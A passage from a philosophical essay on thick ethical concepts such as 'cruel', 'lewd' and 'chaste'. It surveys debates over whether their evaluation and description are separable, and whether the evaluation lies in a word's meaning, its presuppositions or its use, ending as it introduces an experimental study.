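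How much this limit excludes depends on how broadly we describe the type, and Nozick's view shows that this can be a problem. He holds that what people are entitled to depends on how they came to have it. On his view, two distributions could give everyone the same shares, and one could be just and the other unjust because somebody had stolen his share. Yet Elstein and Hurka want to rule out calling a distribution "just" on the ground that generous actions produced it. If they do this by excluding all facts about a distribution's history, then Nozick is misusing the word "just" rather than holding a mistaken theory of distributive justice, and Maria was also misusing it before she read Rawls.

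Elstein and Hurka could broaden the type to include the history of people's holdings. Someone who thought generosity made a distribution just would then be making an evaluative mistake rather than a linguistic one. They say they are not committed to the details of their analyses, so this reply is open to them. But we would then have to decide what belongs to the type before we could use the analysis to tell a legitimate revision from a misuse.

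### Thrasymachus and the admirers of cruelty

Plato's Thrasymachus thinks that justice is whatever serves the ruler's interest, and he despises it. Väyrynen, in *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, imagines him applying this view to distributions and compares him with Nozick and Rawls. The three disagree about which distributions are just, but they all seem to be discussing the same subject. Philosophers often use disputes like the one between Nozick and Rawls to support the claim that evaluation "drives the extension" of thick concepts. Nozick and Rawls may both assume that just distributions have whatever features make distributions good, but Thrasymachus doesn't. If he is still talking about justice, then nothing in the concept requires that just distributions be good.

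The villagers' descendants, who admire cruelty, raise the same problem. If nothing is cruel unless it is bad, they are contradicting themselves.

One reply is that Thrasymachus uses "just" for what *other people* call just. On this reading, he is saying that the distributions they admire merely serve the ruler. This is a natural way to understand someone who wants to expose a respectable ideal as a fraud. It is less convincing for the descendants, who are not repeating other people's usage and may have used "cruel" as a compliment all their lives.

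Elstein and Hurka could also say that a just distribution need only be good in a certain way. Thrasymachus might admit that it is good for keeping order and despise only the people who obey. But Elstein and Hurka regard the trait of justice, the desire to bring about just distributions, as a virtue. If being good is also part of having that virtue, then his contempt for just people raises the same difficulty.

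Elstein and Hurka might instead deny that the three men are discussing the same subject. Väyrynen himself warns that our impressions of disagreement are unreliable, because two speakers may seem to disagree about what a sentence means when they differ only about something it suggests or takes for granted. But Elstein and Hurka relied on such an impression when they said that the egalitarian and the believer in desert share a concept, so dismissing it in the case of Thrasymachus would weaken their own argument.

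None of this counts against embedded evaluations, because Thrasymachus can agree that justice concerns the distribution of things worth having, and the descendants can agree that pain is bad for a crab and still admire people who inflict it.

### Whether context could replace the evaluation

Väyrynen also denies that a description must involve an evaluation just because it is incomplete. Context has to settle how old a redwood or a bumblebee must be to count as old, but nobody concludes that "old" is evaluative. Similarly, a gift that is generous from a pauper may not be generous from a millionaire.

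Väyrynen applies this to a dispute that Elstein and Hurka use to illustrate their view of *selfish*. Suppose you can have ten units of happiness for yourself or give eleven to someone else. A strict impartialist thinks it wrong to keep the ten. Others think that people may favor themselves to some extent, though not if the alternative were a thousand units for someone else. In one sense that Elstein and Hurka distinguish, to call an act selfish is to call it wrong for a reason of this kind, so the two sides disagree about whether keeping the ten is selfish. Väyrynen points out that they could instead agree that it is selfish, and one side could add that it is permissible. Psychologists could also choose a threshold for selfishness in an experiment without deciding what is wrong.

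He adds that if an act has to be wrong to count as selfish, saying that it was wrong *because* it was selfish explains nothing. Elstein and Hurka could answer that it still explains what kind of feature made the act wrong, namely that the agent preferred his own happiness and not, for example, that he broke a promise.

A threshold cannot account for every case. Väyrynen credits Elstein with the point that Nozick and Rawls disagree about what justice is, not about *how* just a distribution has to be to count as just. Väyrynen replies that value-free words can leave a similar question open. Which of two days was more painful may depend on how much weight we give to duration and intensity, and the weights can vary from one conversation to the next. *Courageous* combines even more dimensions, including the value of the goal, the chance of achieving it, the gravity of the danger and the agent's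 resistance to fear. Its meaning excludes some combinations, such as fearlessly facing grave danger for something barely worthwhile, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the dimensions in other cases.

This is a plausible account of many disputes about courage. It fits the dispute about justice less well, because Nozick and Rawls can take part in the same conversation and each will think the other is mistaken, not merely using different weights. Väyrynen can answer that people in a moral discussion may tacitly agree to apply a word according to the correct moral standards, whatever those are. Evaluation would then determine what "just" covers in that discussion, even if the word's meaning didn't require it.

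He denies only that this must happen whenever anyone uses a thick word. His example is someone who says we should respond to terrorism with focused brutality. The speaker may be badly wrong, but doesn't seem confused about what "brutal" means. Kyle's *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* defends the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning.

Elstein and Hurka set out to show that Separability *can* accommodate McDowell's premise, and Väyrynen's argument does not undermine that result. But the argument removes one reason to think their analyses are correct, because a description may fail to determine a word's extension whether or not the word's meaning includes a global evaluation.

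Both accounts allow Maria to change her mind about justice, but they differ about the villagers' descendants. On Elstein and Hurka's account, people who no longer think cruelty is bad must either say that nothing is cruel or use the word for a different concept. On Väyrynen's, they may be able to go on calling the same acts cruel. But if *cruel* contains an embedded evaluation, they would still have to make that evaluation to apply the word. They might admire the man who made his dog fight for a bet, but to call him cruel they would have to judge that the bet was not worth the dog's pain.

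## The view that evaluation and description form one undivided content

Defenders of Inseparability think that a thick concept isn't made up of simpler concepts. They think that calling an act cruel both condemns it and tells us something about it, but that the condemnation and the information are not separate parts. Dancy thinks that even speaking of "combining" evaluation and description is misleading, because it suggests that someone has put two things together. Elstein and Hurka, by contrast, analyze *courageous* into simpler concepts.

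It is hard to say what it means for evaluation and description to form one undivided content. If "descriptive" just means "not evaluative", a concept without parts cannot be both evaluative and descriptive, since it would have to be wholly evaluative and wholly non-evaluative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore states the challenge differently. Defenders of Inseparability have to explain, without mentioning any components, what *cruel* shares with *good* and what it shares with *red*.

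The comparison with *red* is less problematic. *Cruel* seems to pick out a property that some acts have, and it can entail things about those acts without containing a separate part for each entailment. As Dancy points out, being a cow entails not being a horse, but *not a horse* is not part of the concept *cow*. The versions of Inseparability differ mainly over what makes an undivided concept evaluative.

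### Knowing what difference a concept can make

Dancy holds that thick and thin concepts have practical relevance of their own. Water can matter a great deal to someone lost in a desert, but we have to mention her thirst to explain why. If an act would be courageous, we expect this to make some difference to whether someone should do it or how we should regard her, and we don't have to explain why it matters.

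This view affects what it takes to have a thick concept. Someone has the concept *water* if she can tell what is water and what isn't. To have the concept *rude*, she must also be able to tell what difference rudeness makes in the circumstances. Rudeness usually counts against a remark, but sometimes it doesn't matter, and occasionally a situation calls for it. Someone who could pick out rude remarks but had no idea why anyone cared about rudeness would not fully understand the concept.

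A defender of Separability has a simpler explanation, which is that courage matters because *courageous* contains *good* and goodness matters. But then *good* must matter without containing a further concept that makes it matter, and Dancy can ask why *courageous* cannot do the same. Her theory is still more economical, since she accepts unexplained relevance for a few thin concepts, while Dancy accepts it for every thick one.

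The more serious objection, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns reasons for action. Some philosophers, including Williams, hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to her own motivations. If they are right, courage matters to what Anna should do only if she cares about it or about something it serves, much as water matters only if she is thirsty. Dancy's distinction between evaluative and descriptive concepts therefore depends on rejecting a well-known theory of reasons.

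Objectionable thick concepts are also a problem for Dancy. People who see nothing wrong with sexual display may fully understand *lewd* and still deny that lewdness is ever a reason for anything. Dancy could say that they still grasp how lewdness matters to people who disapprove of it. But then the concept's relevance depends on an outlook that a competent user can reject, and it is unclear whether the concept has this relevance on its own.

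### Red and colored

Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas explain the evaluation in a thick concept by comparing *brutal* with *red*. We can explain *human* by starting with *animal* and adding *rational*, which we can understand without knowing what humans are. Nothing we could add to *colored* in this way would give us *red*, because only redness distinguishes red from the other colors. Philosophers call *colored* a determinable and *red* one of its determinates.

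Christine Tappolet had already used this model for a few concepts. She thought *courageous* could be analyzed as *admirable* plus a description, but that *admirable* was a determinate of *good*, because nobody could say what description to add to *good* to get it. Harcourt and Thomas replied that it is just as hard to say what description to add to *admirable* to get *courageous*, so they extended the model to all thick concepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts Tappolet's claim about *admirable*, since the word may mean "worthy of admiration".

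On Harcourt and Thomas's view, being brutal is a specific way of being bad in some respect. This explains why "brutal" is more informative than "bad", just as "red" is more informative than "colored". On their view, brutality matters because the concept *brutal* gets its practical relevance from *bad*, although *bad* is not one of its parts.

But the relation between thick and thin concepts differs in some important ways from the relation between *red* and *colored*. Nothing can be red and yellow all over, whereas an act can be both selfish and brutal. According to Kirchin, Harcourt and Thomas claim only that thick and thin concepts meet the minimal requirements for the relation that *red* has to *colored*, so perhaps Harcourt and Thomas can do without this kind of exclusion. They would then need another account of which concepts belong together. *Red* is usually grouped with *blue* and not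 with *square* because a thing cannot be red and blue in the same place, but can be red and square.

The comparison also seems to fix whether each thick concept is positive or negative. Whatever is red must be colored, so whatever is rude would have to be bad. Yet rudeness is sometimes harmless or even called for. Harcourt and Thomas can reply that they mean bad *in some respect*. If someone rudely interrupts a speaker to warn the audience of a fire, the rudeness may count slightly against the interruption, even though it was right overall.

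This reply is less convincing for one of Kirchin's examples. A poem about a raw and painful subject may fail because it is elegant. One could insist that its elegance is still good in some respect, but the elegance is what spoils the poem.

### Evaluation without a fixed valence

Kirchin concludes that a single thick concept covers a range of evaluations. A reader can call a poem elegant to praise it, to criticize it, or just to compare it with another poem. The range must include favorable or unfavorable uses, but Kirchin thinks the reader evaluates the poem even when she is neither for it nor against it. He argues that this flexibility suits Inseparability better than Separability. If *elegant* were a description plus approval, we would seem to need a second concept, the same description plus disapproval, for a poem made worse by its elegance.

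Brent Kyle disagrees in his review of Simon Kirchin's book *Thick Evaluation*, arguing that the valence of a complex concept can vary even if it contains a thin concept. The concept *good liar* plainly contains *good*, yet a spymaster may use it to praise a recruit and a worried friend may use it as a warning. Kirchin thinks that *ought* can be neutral in some uses, so a defender of Separability could also make *ought* the component that explains why a thick concept is sometimes neutral. If Kyle is right, this flexibility in valence is not evidence for either side.

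Kyle also objects that Kirchin has not shown that anyone can evaluate a thing without being for it or against it. Kirchin says that a reader who neutrally calls a novel macabre is still evaluating it, because she relies on an understanding of the word that covers its use in praise and blame. Kyle compares her with an estate agent who lists a house as having vaulted ceilings. The agent doesn't care about ceilings but mentions them because some buyers will like them and others won't. She too relies on an understanding that covers favorable and unfavorable reactions, yet she seems only to be giving information.

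Kirchin holds that a community's judgment settles which concepts are evaluative, and that this judgment depends on things like how often people use a concept to praise or criticize and how much those uses matter. As Kyle notes, this does not explain why *macabre* should count as evaluative and *vaulted ceiling* should not.

Kirchin might answer that anyone can learn to recognize vaulted ceilings without knowing that people have feelings about them, whereas nobody could learn *macabre* without some sense of why corpses and graves disturb us. That difference is real, but it raises again the doubts about whether McDowell's outsider must fail. It also shows at most that people need to understand certain reactions to use the word, not that a reader who has no such reaction to this novel is evaluating it.

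### Revising an undivided concept

If every difference in content makes a different concept, every change of criteria replaces the concept, whether or not Separability is true. This is because removing one component from a complex concept leaves a different content. Suppose the villagers began to call neglect cruel and no longer required the pain to be deliberate. *Cruel* may have no part that they could drop while keeping the rest, but on this assumption they would have replaced the concept even if it did.

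Some philosophers accept that. Queloz (2025), in *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, allows that concepts may be immutable. On this view, people change their *conceptualizations*, the ways of thinking and valuing that give them the concepts they have, and so change which concepts they use. The villagers would have replaced one concept with another. This matters in practice because, as Queloz says, adopting a concept makes a new pattern of reasoning available. Once neglect counts as cruel, the fact that a man forgot his dog can be a reason to shun him.

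Kirchin instead allows people to have different conceptions of the same concept. He imagines an anthropologist who visits a group with a word much like our "taboo". If they apply it to foods and games that she would never have thought taboo, she may decide that they share our concept *taboo* but have a different conception of it. But if the word stopped applying after dark and covered only what physically disabled people do, she would have good reason to say that they have another concept, which Kirchin calls "schmaboo". He doubts there is a sharp line between such cases and expects that she will have to judge each one on its details.

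An undivided concept can therefore develop, as long as it can remain the same concept without having a component that stays the same. People could gradually come to count some rusty browns as red without dividing *red* into parts. In the same way, the villagers and their grandparents could share one concept of cruelty but have different conceptions of it.

The versions of Inseparability disagree about the descendants who admire cruelty. On Harcourt and Thomas's view, cruelty is a way of being bad, so these people must either be mistaken about cruelty or have another concept. On the same view, "cruel" must keep its negative valence when the villagers extend it to neglect, provided it still stands for a way of being bad. But this doesn't help the villagers decide whether neglect *is* bad, and if it isn't, they are wrong to call it cruel in that sense.

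Dancy allows the relevance of a thick concept to vary from case to case. It is less clear whether he could say that people have the concept *cruel* if they always count cruelty in an act's favor, unless it is enough that they understand why their ancestors condemned cruelty.

Kirchin can accept the reversal most easily. Hare noted that somebody might say the cruelty of an action was what made it such fun, so favorable uses of "cruel" already occur. The descendants have made this unusual use the normal one. But if Kirchin is right about this, a community can keep its concept of cruelty while losing its horror of cruel acts, so villagers who want their grandchildren to go on condemning such acts would need to pass on more than the concept.

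### Williams's hypertraditional society

Williams thought people are more likely to lose a thick concept than to reverse it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he imagined a "hypertraditional" society where everyone lives in much the same way and hardly anyone reflects on it. Its members judge conduct entirely by thick concepts and have no concept as general as *good*.

Williams argued that people who use thick concepts can know things by means of them. He thought science aims at a different kind of knowledge, which would describe the world independently of any human perspective. But some people are better than others at seeing that a thick concept applies, and the rest can learn from them. If a friend tells you that it would be cowardly to leave now, you may discover something you had missed. Williams thought that thin concepts such as "wrong" work differently, since hardly anybody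 would say that abortion is probably wrong because a professor qualified in the subject thinks so.

Suppose a woman in this society knows that her brother's joke was blasphemous. She meets traders who joke about the gods, and begins to wonder whether it is good to judge people in this way. She needs a thin concept such as *good* to ask this, because she is standing back from the thick concepts her society taught her. She decides that it isn't good, and in time she stops thinking of jokes as blasphemous.

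She has not discovered that her brother's joke was innocent, but according to Williams she can no longer know that it was blasphemous, because she has lost the concept she would need to think so. He concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".

A. W. Moore, whom Kirchin quotes, uses this conclusion against Separability. If *blasphemous* were a description with condemnation added, reflection would remove only the condemnation. The woman would still know the descriptive part, for example that the joke mocked the gods, and Williams's claim would be a needlessly paradoxical way of saying something harmless. The argument shows that Williams's claim fits badly with a simple form of Separability, but it counts against Separability only if reflection does destroy the woman's knowledge, which a defender of Hare would deny.

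Kirchin adds that after such a change people don't usually adopt a neutral concept for the same things. They classed certain jokes together only because they condemned them, so they no longer have a reason to group them. That is plausible, but Separability can explain it just as well, since someone who no longer minds mockery of the gods has little use for a word that means only "mocking the gods".

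Williams's argument also depends on the order in which people acquire concepts. If nobody could understand *blasphemous* without already having the concept *bad*, the woman had *bad* before she reflected, and calling a blasphemous joke bad could not have made her lose *blasphemous*. Williams denied that thin concepts come first in this way, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he gave no argument against the view. He may have thought that we understand thin concepts only through thick ones. He would then need to explain how someone who reflects can keep *bad* after losing the concepts through which she understood it. Perhaps she needs only *some* thick concepts, and can give up *blasphemous* while she keeps *kind* and *cowardly*.

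Reflection does not always undermine a concept. Williams himself thought *just* could survive it unusually well, and Kirchin suspects the same of *kind* and *brave*. A person who compares her society with another might look at how much pain each causes, whether each pushes some groups aside, and how long people live. She could end up more confident in some of her concepts.

### Keeping the concept without its old point

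Rejecting her society's outlook doesn't necessarily mean that the woman loses the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she might keep it but put it aside as no longer suitable for describing her own experience, or she might give it a new evaluative point. A comedian who advertises his show as blasphemous does something like the latter, since he expects the word to attract people.

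If she puts the concept aside, her case poses little problem for defenders of Inseparability. She still understands why people condemned blasphemy, though she no longer agrees with them, and that understanding may be all it takes to have the concept. Williams said that an anthropologist can learn a concept by grasping its point imaginatively, so it would be odd if a woman who once lived by this concept had a weaker grasp of it than a visitor. His claim about lost knowledge then looks too strong. She can still think that the joke was blasphemous, though she would not say so in her own voice.

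Giving the concept a new point concedes more to Separability. If the comedian has the same concept as the people he offends, their condemnation cannot be essential to it. To that extent, the concept would resemble the one Hare described, which keeps its description when people change the "prescriptive flag". Harcourt and Thomas could not accept that the condemnation is inessential, because on their view a way of being bad cannot turn into a way of being good.

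However, this does not show that *blasphemous* has a descriptive component that anyone could understand independently of the evaluation. The comedian may know which jokes are blasphemous only because he can imagine what would shock a believer. If so, he rejects the believer's evaluation but still relies on it to apply the word. Kirchin could add that *blasphemous* always had a range of possible evaluations and that the comedian has chosen another one from it. The concession is therefore that a speaker can use the concept without endorsing its usual evaluation, but Hare needed the stronger claim that a speaker can grasp the description without understanding that evaluation at all.

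### Blackburn on "cute"

Blackburn also objects to Inseparability on moral grounds. He thinks it makes some thick concepts hard to criticize. His example is "cute" applied to adult women. In his view, men who use the word this way are responding with admiration or desire to a childlike, unthreatening appearance, or to signs that a woman is willing to be subservient. Women who use it may respond with envy and try to be cute themselves.

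Blackburn argues that we must separate what people respond to from how they respond if we are to say what is wrong with admiring a woman for being cute. We can then accept that she looks childlike and unthreatening but deny that this is anything to admire. If we say only that some people perceive cuteness and react suitably, while others fail to perceive it, we cannot say what is wrong with the first group. Blackburn suspects that talk of undivided concepts can disguise complacency.

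The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that an undivided concept can still *entail* a general description. Perhaps nobody can say in neutral terms exactly what makes someone cute, but a defender of Inseparability can agree that it has to do with a childlike and unthreatening appearance. A critic can then argue that no such feature makes an adult woman worthy of admiration.

I think this reply answers the charge as Blackburn states it. Critics need to identify what is objectionable in the use of a concept, and they can do that without a description that fits every case. If a manager calls a new engineer cute, her colleague can object that he is praising her for seeming harmless. The objection would be no stronger if the colleague could also say precisely which faces and voices the manager finds cute. To find out whether the manager is responding to signs of subservience,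 we would have to observe him, not analyze the concept.

Kirchin also replies that defenders of Inseparability can criticize a concept with other concepts, thick and thin. They can say that it is unkind to talk about women in this way, and point to the hurt it causes and the lives it makes worse. He adds that separating the description from the admiration would not settle the argument. Suppose the manager agrees with every neutral statement about the engineer's appearance and still admires it. Blackburn then has to explain why the manager shouldn't, and can appeal only to the kinds of harm that Kirchin would also mention.

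The reply from entailment leaves a difficulty for Harcourt and Thomas. If being cute is a way of being good, a critic who thinks there is nothing good about being cute has to deny that the engineer is cute, or refuse to use the word. The critic may prefer to say, "She is cute, and there is nothing good about that." Whether the critic contradicts herself depends on whether the praise is part of the meaning of "cute" or only of the way people usually use it. Some defenders of Separability face the same difficulty, since Elstein and Hurka's analyses also make a positive evaluation a condition for falling under certain concepts.

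## Whether evaluation belongs to a thick word's meaning or to its use

The critic of "cute" wants to keep the word's description and reject its praise. Philippa Foot used the word "rude" in "Moral Arguments" (1958) to argue that with some words, nobody can accept the right description of an act and still reject the evaluation.

Foot opposed the view that a moral argument can always break down because two people may agree about the facts and still have no way to settle whether an act was wrong. She noted that "rude" expresses disapproval, but that we can't apply it to whatever we disapprove of. In her view, behavior is rude when it causes offense by showing a lack of respect. Suppose a guest yawns loudly through his host's speech, and the host takes offense at the disrespect. Foot thought that if someone agreed this had happened but denied that the guest was rude, we would ask him what he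 *would* call rude. So the description entails that the guest was rude. If rude behavior is always bad in some way, the description also entails that he did something bad. A conclusion about value then follows from facts alone, which philosophers who follow David Hume hold is impossible.

A common reply runs the same argument with "lewd":

1. The dance was an overt sexual display.
2. So it was lewd.
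3. So it was bad in a certain way.

Someone can agree that a dance was openly sexual and see nothing bad in it without contradicting herself. If both steps followed from the meanings of the words, accepting the description would commit her to condemning the dance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply is modeled on the one Hare gave Foot in 1963, which used slurs instead of "lewd".

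The reply shows that at least one step fails, but not which one. Foot compared people who accept the description but refuse to use the word to someone who calls something a dried plum but won't call it a prune, even though it is one. If "lewd" works like that, the dance was lewd whether or not we like the word, and the mistake is in the step from "lewd" to "bad".

Eklund also questions Foot's description of rudeness. If "causes offense" means only that somebody took offense, the description may fit behavior that isn't rude. If it means that the offense was justified, the description already contains an evaluation. But he thinks a detailed description of one clear case, such as the guest's yawning, may avoid the problem. We would still infer "That was rude" directly from that description, even if nobody can say what all rude behavior has in common.

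### Words that people refuse to use

Some people reject the usual evaluations of thick concepts other than *lewd*, too. Atheists are likely to find *blasphemous* objectionable, and a capitalist who sees nothing bad in selfishness may think the same of *selfish*. The philosopher Graham Priest argued in effect that *sexually perverted* is objectionable because its users assume that sex has a natural purpose and that sex which doesn't serve it deserves condemnation. People can be wrong to find a concept objectionable, because whether it is depends on whether we ought to reject the values that go with it.

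Foot allowed that a man might reject the whole practice of praising and blaming people for their manners. He would refuse to discuss what is rude, so arguments with him about it would never begin. Oscar Wilde similarly said that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. But Eklund points out that refusing to use a word doesn't change the facts. If the guest's yawning entails that he did something bad, then he did, whatever words we use.

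Wilde's policy also leaves open whether anything is blasphemous. Someone who objects to "lewd" could say that nothing is lewd, as Elstein and Hurka's view implies, or that some things are lewd but no worse for being lewd. Eklund prefers the second answer, because it is hard to deny that the clearest examples of lewd behavior are lewd. But this is awkward to say, because "Yes, that was lewd" sounds like condemnation. A good account of the evaluation in "lewd" should explain both why the word seems to fit these cases and why the objector doesn't want to use it.

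### In the statement, taken for granted, or in the background

"Isolde is chaste" describes Isolde's sexual restraint and usually praises her for it. Philosophers disagree about how the praise gets across.

On the *meaning account*, which most writers on thick concepts accept, the praise in "Isolde is chaste" is part of what the sentence states, just as "Tom is a bachelor" states that Tom is unmarried. On this view, if sexual restraint isn't good in any way, it is false that Isolde is chaste. Defenders of Inseparability hold a version of this account, and so do Elstein and Hurka.

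On the *presupposition account*, which Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic developed in 2016, a speaker who calls Isolde chaste takes it for granted that restraint is good, but doesn't state it. Similarly, a man who says "I don't regret being a member of the Communist Party" states something about his regrets and takes it for granted that he was a member. People may still have to learn the presupposition when they learn the word "chaste". If so, the evaluation belongs to the word's conventional meaning, but not to what the sentence states.

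On the *use account*, which Väyrynen defended in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), the conventional meaning of "chaste" doesn't include the judgment that chaste people are good in some way. But everyone knows that people who call others chaste nearly always admire restraint, so hearers assume this speaker does too. Väyrynen says that the evaluation is normally "not at issue". The conversation is about whether Isolde fits the description, and the praise stays in the background unless somebody challenges it. He denies only that the word's meaning includes a global evaluation, so his account can still allow an embedded one, such as the value of the goal in *courageous*.

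If the use account is right, thick concepts matter less to ethics than many philosophers have thought. Foot's attempt to derive values from facts using "rude" would fail. The debate over Inseparability would rest on a mistake, because "chaste" would have no evaluative meaning to separate from its descriptive meaning. Some philosophers would then say that these words are loaded but don't express thick concepts, because there are none.

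The presupposition account has some trouble explaining conversations between people who disagree. When a stranger mentions his sister, he presupposes that he has one, and we normally accept it. Suppose Isolde's aunt describes Isolde as chaste to a niece who thinks chastity is silly. The niece can learn something about Isolde without accepting that restraint is good. This is easier to explain if the praise is only a background implication, which the hearer doesn't have to accept. Cepollaro and Stojanovic might answer that only the speaker has to take a presupposition for granted, but then their account would be close to Väyrynen's.

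### Denials, questions and second thoughts

One way linguists test whether a sentence states something or conveys it another way is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "I regret joining the party" and "I don't regret joining the party" both presuppose that I joined, so negating the sentence doesn't remove that information.

The praise in "chaste" also seems to survive in sentences that don't state that anyone is chaste. People who object to the word don't want to say "Isolde is chaste," but they are also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or "Isolde might be chaste," or to ask "Is Isolde chaste?" Their reluctance is hard to explain if the evaluation is part of what a speaker states. Eklund argues that if "lewd" just meant "openly sexual and blameworthy," people who thought open sexuality blameless could happily say that a dance wasn't lewd.

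Another test is whether a speaker can take back what she has conveyed. If someone asks a woman whether she is coming to a party and she replies, "I have to work," he will conclude that she isn't coming. The philosopher Paul Grice called this a *conversational implicature*, because the hearer works it out by assuming that her reply is relevant. She can cancel it without contradiction by adding, "but I don't mean that I won't come." By contrast, "Isolde is chaste, but I'm not saying that's good in any way" sounds wrong to most people. Blackburn has sometimes suggested that thick words convey their evaluations by conversational implicature, but both tests count against this suggestion. Implicatures seldom survive denial, since if the woman had said "I don't have to work," she wouldn't have suggested that she would miss the party.

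Speakers may be able to suspend the evaluation less directly. Someone with no view about the value of restraint might say that, whether or not it is a good thing, we can truthfully and neutrally describe Isolde as chaste. In an example of Eklund's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who enjoyed a carnival complains that it wasn't lewd and hopes next year's will be. Nobody could say in the same way that Tom is a bachelor whether or not he is married. If the sentences about Isolde and the carnival are acceptable and literal, the evaluation is probably not part of what they state.

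This evidence is weaker than that from denials and questions. People disagree about whether such sentences sound right, and some of the sentences need a suitable setting. The person at the carnival may also be borrowing a prude's word as a joke. Eklund adds that people can do the same with thin words. Milton's Satan says "Evil, be thou my good," and nobody concludes that "evil" is neutral. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a contrast with slurs. A sentence saying that Hans can be neutrally described by a slur for Germans, whether or not that is a bad thing, sounds much worse than the sentence about Isolde. So the evaluation in "chaste" may be easier to set aside than the contempt in a slur.

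### Kyle's explanation of the reluctance

Kyle defends the meaning account with two explanations of why people who object to the word "chaste" avoid it even in denials and questions. One explanation concerns denials. "She isn't happy" means only that she lacks happiness, but we usually take it to suggest that she is unhappy. Similarly, "Isolde isn't chaste" suggests that she is unchaste, and objectors don't want to call anyone unchaste either.

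Kyle explains the other sentences, "Is Isolde chaste?" and "Isolde might be chaste", differently. If restraint isn't good and praise is part of the meaning of "chaste", then nobody is chaste. Someone who asks the question or makes the claim treats it as a real possibility that Isolde is chaste, so an objector who believes that nobody could be chaste has no reason to do either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that Kyle needs two mechanisms where his rivals need only one. A single explanation is better if it covers all the cases, but it may not. For example, people might avoid saying "Isolde isn't chaste" because it seems to criticize her, and avoid asking "Is Isolde chaste?" because it seems to endorse an old-fashioned standard.

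I think a bigger problem for Kyle is that objectors so rarely say what they should believe on his account. People who stopped believing in witches said that there were none. If "chaste" is equally empty, people who stop valuing restraint should be ready to say, "Nobody has ever been chaste." Kyle can reply that this sounds like a complaint about everybody's sex life, and that objectors should add, "or unchaste either." Even then, many of them would probably think the sentence false, because they know what kind of person people call chaste.

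### Eklund's default assumptions

Eklund agrees that "lewd" is true of some things that aren't bad, but thinks that the evaluation is still part of its meaning. To support this, he imagines communities whose language is like ours except for one word. In one community, people apply "good" to the same things as we do, but use it to condemn them. In another, they use "good" to praise, but apply it to different things. The second community seems to mean what we mean by "good". By contrast, people who call the same things "athletic" as we do, but without admiration, seem to mean what we mean by that word. Eklund thinks that "lewd" would change its meaning if people either applied it to different things or used it to express a different evaluation, as we should expect if both the description and the evaluation belong to its meaning.

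He admits that such arguments are speculative, and a defender of the use account will disagree with his verdict about "lewd". But if he is right, changing either the criteria for a thick word or its value changes the word's meaning.

Eklund then has to explain how badness can be part of the meaning of "lewd" if some lewd things aren't bad. He suggests that understanding a word may involve accepting certain claims by default, even if they turn out to be untrue. For example, anyone who understands "looks red" is inclined to agree that if one patch of color looks red, so does any patch that we can't tell apart from it. But a long row of patches can run from red to yellow with no visible difference between neighbors, so the principle can't always hold. Someone who gives it up for this reason still understands "looks red".

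In the same way, people who understand "lewd" may start by assuming that overt sexual displays are lewd and that lewd things are bad. They can reject either assumption if they have a special reason, such as a different view of sex. The word then applies to whatever comes closest to satisfying the assumptions, as long as it comes close enough. This would also explain why Foot's argument seems convincing.

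The weak point is the idea that understanding a word requires accepting anything at all. Timothy Williamson points out that experts reject even basic laws of logic and still understand the words in them. Eklund answers that these experts have special reasons, and that we might well doubt that someone who rejected such a law for no reason understood it. This is a good answer about logicians, but it is less convincing about a girl who grows up where nobody admires sexual restraint and learns "chaste" as a neutral description. She has no special reason to reject the usual assumption, because she never held it. On Eklund's account, she has presumably learned a different meaning.

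### What happens to "chaste" when nobody values chastity

Suppose that Isolde's town once admired sexual restraint and no longer cares about it, although people can still tell who is restrained.

On the meaning account, the townspeople should say that nobody was ever chaste, though they will be wrong if restraint is good. If they keep calling Isolde chaste as a neutral description, they have given the word a new meaning.

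On the presupposition account, if restraint was never good, whether it was ever true that Isolde was chaste depends on what happens when a presupposition is false. Many philosophers and linguists think the sentence is then neither true nor false, so it was never true that she was chaste. Others think such a sentence can still convey a truth, here that she is restrained. Either way, the townspeople will tend to avoid "chaste" as long as people who use it seem to take the value of restraint for granted. If that presupposition is part of the word's conventional meaning and their children use the word without it, the word has lost part of its meaning, though it may still describe the same people.

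On the use account, Isolde was chaste before the change and still is. People who call her chaste may have to explain that they don't mean it as a compliment, until hearers stop expecting admiration. The word's meaning stays the same, so only the value changes, which is the kind of change Hare expected with secondarily evaluative words.

On Eklund's account, Isolde can be chaste even if restraint isn't good. But when people no longer learn to assume that chaste people are good in some way, the meaning of "chaste" has changed.

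These accounts could all fit the same history, in which people first avoid the word and later use it neutrally. We could not tell from that history alone whether the old meaning had survived. Evidence of what people said in between would help, for example whether they said that nobody was chaste or that Isolde was chaste and it didn't matter.

### Praise in one context and criticism in another

People don't have to wait for a change in their values to use a thick word with a different valence. Blackburn points out that "frugal", usually a compliment, is a criticism of someone whose main job is to be hospitable. A football fan who asks the authorities not to change "this beautiful and brutal game" seems to be praising its brutality. Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, sets out the argument that others have based on such examples:

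1. The valence of thick words varies with context.
2. If it does, the evaluations they convey are not part of their meaning.
3. So those evaluations belong to the way people use the words.

The reason for the second premise is that a word's meaning should stay the same whenever people use it literally in normal contexts. For example, "bachelor" can't imply being eligible to marry in some conversations and not in others.

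Although Väyrynen favors the use account, he does not think this argument supports it. A speaker may mean something that her words do not. If I call a fresh plum a prune, I may be thinking of plums in general, but "prune" still means a dried plum. Likewise, "frugal" may keep its positive meaning even when someone uses it to criticize a host. Dancy's view allows another explanation, that the meaning itself includes different valences in different contexts. Defenders of the meaning account can therefore explain the examples as well as their opponents can. For the same reason, an occasional cheerful use of "cruel" doesn't show that the villagers' descendants could admire cruelty and keep the word's meaning.

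### Asking people whether a speaker contradicts herself

Philosophers have mostly relied on their own sense of which sentences sound contradictory. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, tested the direct form of cancellation on other people. They recruited 868 native English speakers online and analyzed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training on what a contradiction is. Participants read statements such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy" and rated whether the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes").

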